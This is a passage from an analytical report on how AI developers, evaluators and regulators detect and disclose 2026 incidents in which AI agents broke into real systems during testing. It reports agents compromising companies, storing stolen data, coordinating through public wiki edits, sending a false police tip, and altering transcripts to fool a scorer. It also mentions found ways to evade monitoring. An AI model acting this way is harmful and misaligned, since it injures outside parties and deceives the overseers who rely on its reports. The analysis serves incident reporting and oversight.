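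OpenAI probably benefited too, because it learned about another incident of its own within eight days. The models in earlier sections leave out this benefit of self-reporting. A developer that publicly describes a failure gives its suppliers and rivals a reason to look for the same failure, and some of what they find may involve that developer.

In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic discovered that its first search had left out a set of test runs with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had overlooked the January break-in despite having access to all its own records, so rivals monitoring from outside will miss many more.

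The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, during tests that deliberately gave models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's paper, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), none succeeded. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and worked with GitHub, the software-sharing site where much of it took place, to notify the users involved.

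In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site's operators marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the case "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other coverage.

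The table shows who noticed each incident and who heard about it.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before anyone noticed | Who heard about it, in order | Who else held evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Days (OpenAI took until 20 July) | Police and public from Hugging Face, then Hugging Face and public from OpenAI | Hugging Face and online services the agents used |
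| Three Anthropic cases, from April | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | Irregular and the victims, then the public | The victims and a public software library |
| Fourth Anthropic case, January | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About 7 months | The victims, then the public in September | The victims |
| UK AISI's tests, 25–28 July | UK AISI | 3 days at most | GitHub, its users and the two developers (order unclear), then the public | GitHub and its users |
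| OpenAI's case at Irregular | Irregular | Not published | OpenAI on 29 July, then the public on 4 August | The owner of the website |
| Meta's case at Irregular | Probably Irregular | Not published | Meta, then the press and public by 5 August | The affected company |
| Google's three intrusions, May | Probably Irregular | About 2 months | Google in late July, the victims, then the public on 18 September | The victims |
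| Claude's false tip, July | Anthropic | About 2 months | The police and public (order unclear) | The police website |

An evaluator probably noticed first in four of the eight rows, the developer in three and the victim in one. No published account identifies a rival developer that had evidence of any of these break-ins before it was disclosed.

### Silence after finding out

Google's case is a better test of willingness to disclose, because Google knew about the intrusions for about seven weeks before the public did. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. According to Willison, Google's reasons were that the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google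 confirmed the intrusions after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on fixing the tests, but it didn't tell the public, which had nothing to repair but could have learned from the case. By then, Irregular had warned the other developers it considered relevant, so Google's silence probably left few of its rivals exposed to the same fault. Google may also have told its rivals privately through the Forum, which wouldn't have left a public record.

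Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it. The company promised "a full retrospective" after its investigation (Fortune, 2026). Meta had known for only about a week, so it may have been planning to publish anyway. Except in the later Anthropic cases, OpenAI and Anthropic each published within about six days of learning about their cases. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the attack on Hugging Face, which had already announced it and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. Anthropic had more choice, since neither of the victims it reached had noticed anything.

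### Whether rivals could have sent useful warnings

A break-in by a model leaves traces in the victim's records and at the services the agents pass through. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used a cloud hosting company and a service where they stored stolen data. OpenAI said in late July that it had identified four accounts on four services that its models had accessed with publicly exposed credentials, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. A favour exchange limited to AI developers would include none of these companies.

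In the password scheme, the thief has a reason to visit the monitoring site, but OpenAI's agents had no reason to pass through Anthropic's systems on the way to Hugging Face.

Some AI companies received part of the evidence when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with their commercial models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the attackers' commands looked like an attack in progress. Hugging Face didn't name the providers. The providers couldn't have known whose agents had written the commands, and Hugging Face had already found the break-in. But when a breached company sends attack records to an AI model, the model's provider gets an early sign of the breach. Developers could give verified victims a way past the filters and ask their permission to warn others.

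Rivals could also search public websites. In September, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, which anyone can edit. Willison records that the first test edits were made on 11 May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits starting on 12 May, along with hundreds of thousands of data queries. Three of the researchers also reported an attack that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, made in May on RubyGems, a public software library.

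Four outsiders found messages that had been public for about four months, so a rival's security team could have found them too. Looking for traces of one another's agents on wikis, code-sharing sites and software libraries would be a practical monitoring favour because it needs no access to a competitor's systems. Working out whose agents left the traces is difficult, and Hugging Face couldn't do it by itself even with more than 17,000 recorded events. A developer could make this easier by giving its test agents a marker that it would recognise if someone sent it a sample of the traces.

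The most valuable warning, however, would have been about the fault at Irregular. If Anthropic had discovered its January break-in within days and told every other developer that used Irregular for testing, Google would have had about four months to check its tests before Gemini's intrusions in May. Rivals would only have had to hear about the incident from Anthropic and check their own tests, without observing it themselves.

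Sharing a supplier also gives developers a stronger incentive to report. By the arithmetic in the opening example, four developers with the same tester could sustain even self-reports that harm the developer making them with a discount factor of 4/9 (about 0.44), provided that everyone notices when a member fails to report.

A supplier can warn its customers directly, and Irregular seems to have done so within days. Developers could require this in their contracts, with a deadline for telling every customer about a fault that affects more than one of them. A supplier has reasons to hide its mistakes, so the clause would work best if each customer also had the right to tell the others.

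### What the law requires

Developers now have some legal duties to report incidents, but to governments, not to rivals.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
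| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

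The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for developers that sign it. They must send a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026, after most of the break-ins.

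Nobody was killed or injured in the 2026 incidents, so only the California law's rule about deception might apply. The rule covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, OpenAI's agents had altered parts of the transcript to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their methods. This could count as deceiving the developer, or only as cheating on a test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they probably fall outside the law.

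The EU's rules may cover more, because the code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks involving a model. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that a company never releases.

Outsiders can't easily tell which reports developers have filed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. Google could have reported its case to the state in August and still appeared silent until September. Rivals can't rely on these laws for warnings because an annual summary would arrive too late.

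A reporting duty can nevertheless make it easier to tell peers. Suppose the law already forces a developer to make an incident public, and this publicity accounts for 4 of the 5 it loses by disclosing under the original access rule. It then loses only 1 more by telling peers the details. With access still worth 8, the detection probability needed for it to share them falls from 38% to about 11% (1/9).

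A duty to report confidentially helps less. If only the state hears about the incident, the developer could still lose customers if a rival leaked the details. The duty mainly removes the fear that the regulator will find out through the exchange, which probably matters less to the developer than lawsuits and bad press.

### How fear of liability affects reports

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A developer deciding whether to report a break-in by its own model has to consider that the victim might be less friendly than Hugging Face was.

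California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had announced its role in the attack a day after finding the connection and later published a detailed account of the warning signs its staff had missed. Other developers could conclude that openness doesn't prevent a lawsuit and that a frank report gives the plaintiff material to use against them.

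Suppose this fear raises the loss from disclosure from 5 to 8. A developer would then report only if the chance of detection were at least 50%, up from 38%, assuming it would face the same lawsuit if someone else exposed the incident. If courts or regulators added a penalty of 6 for concealment, that threshold would fall to 8/22, or about 36%. Liability for causing an incident therefore discourages reporting, but an extra penalty for hiding it can offset that effect.

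*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends clarifying who is liable for incidents and requiring developers to disclose the worst ones, as US securities rules already require companies to do with cyber incidents. Developers could report other incidents to a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's for aviation. The database would suit incidents like Google's, which caused no reported harm but revealed a fault that other developers shared. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for an attack as unusual as the one on Hugging Face.

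### Evaluators inside the developers

Evaluators had the best view of these incidents, and by autumn 2026 some had much more access than before. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it read records from outside the period of the break-ins, and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with it for eight weeks, with the option to extend. After documenting dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, METR had also urged developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

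Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

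Insiders can find weaknesses that no competitor could see. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test in which two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Outside review can also help less directly, as when Anthropic found the fourth Anthropic break-in while preparing records for an outsider to read.

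An evaluator adds to the pressure to self-report only if it can tell someone other than the developer. Suppose rivals have a 10% chance of exposing a concealed incident and an embedded evaluator has an independent 35% chance of finding it. If the evaluator may tell the group, the chance of exposure rises to about 42%, just above the 38% that the access rule requires. If it may tell only the developer, the chance stays at 10%. Irregular seems to have told each developer about its own case, and the public learned of Google's case from the press seven weeks later.

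Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so a developer that can end the arrangement has some influence even without a veto. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

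METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may notice when the two have the same fault. It would presumably need permission to warn one about something it learned at the other. The developers could give that permission in advance for a limited set of facts, such as the name of a misconfigured supplier or a flaw in software they both use. The warnings could leave out which developer had the incident, but with only two involved, the recipient would know it was the other.
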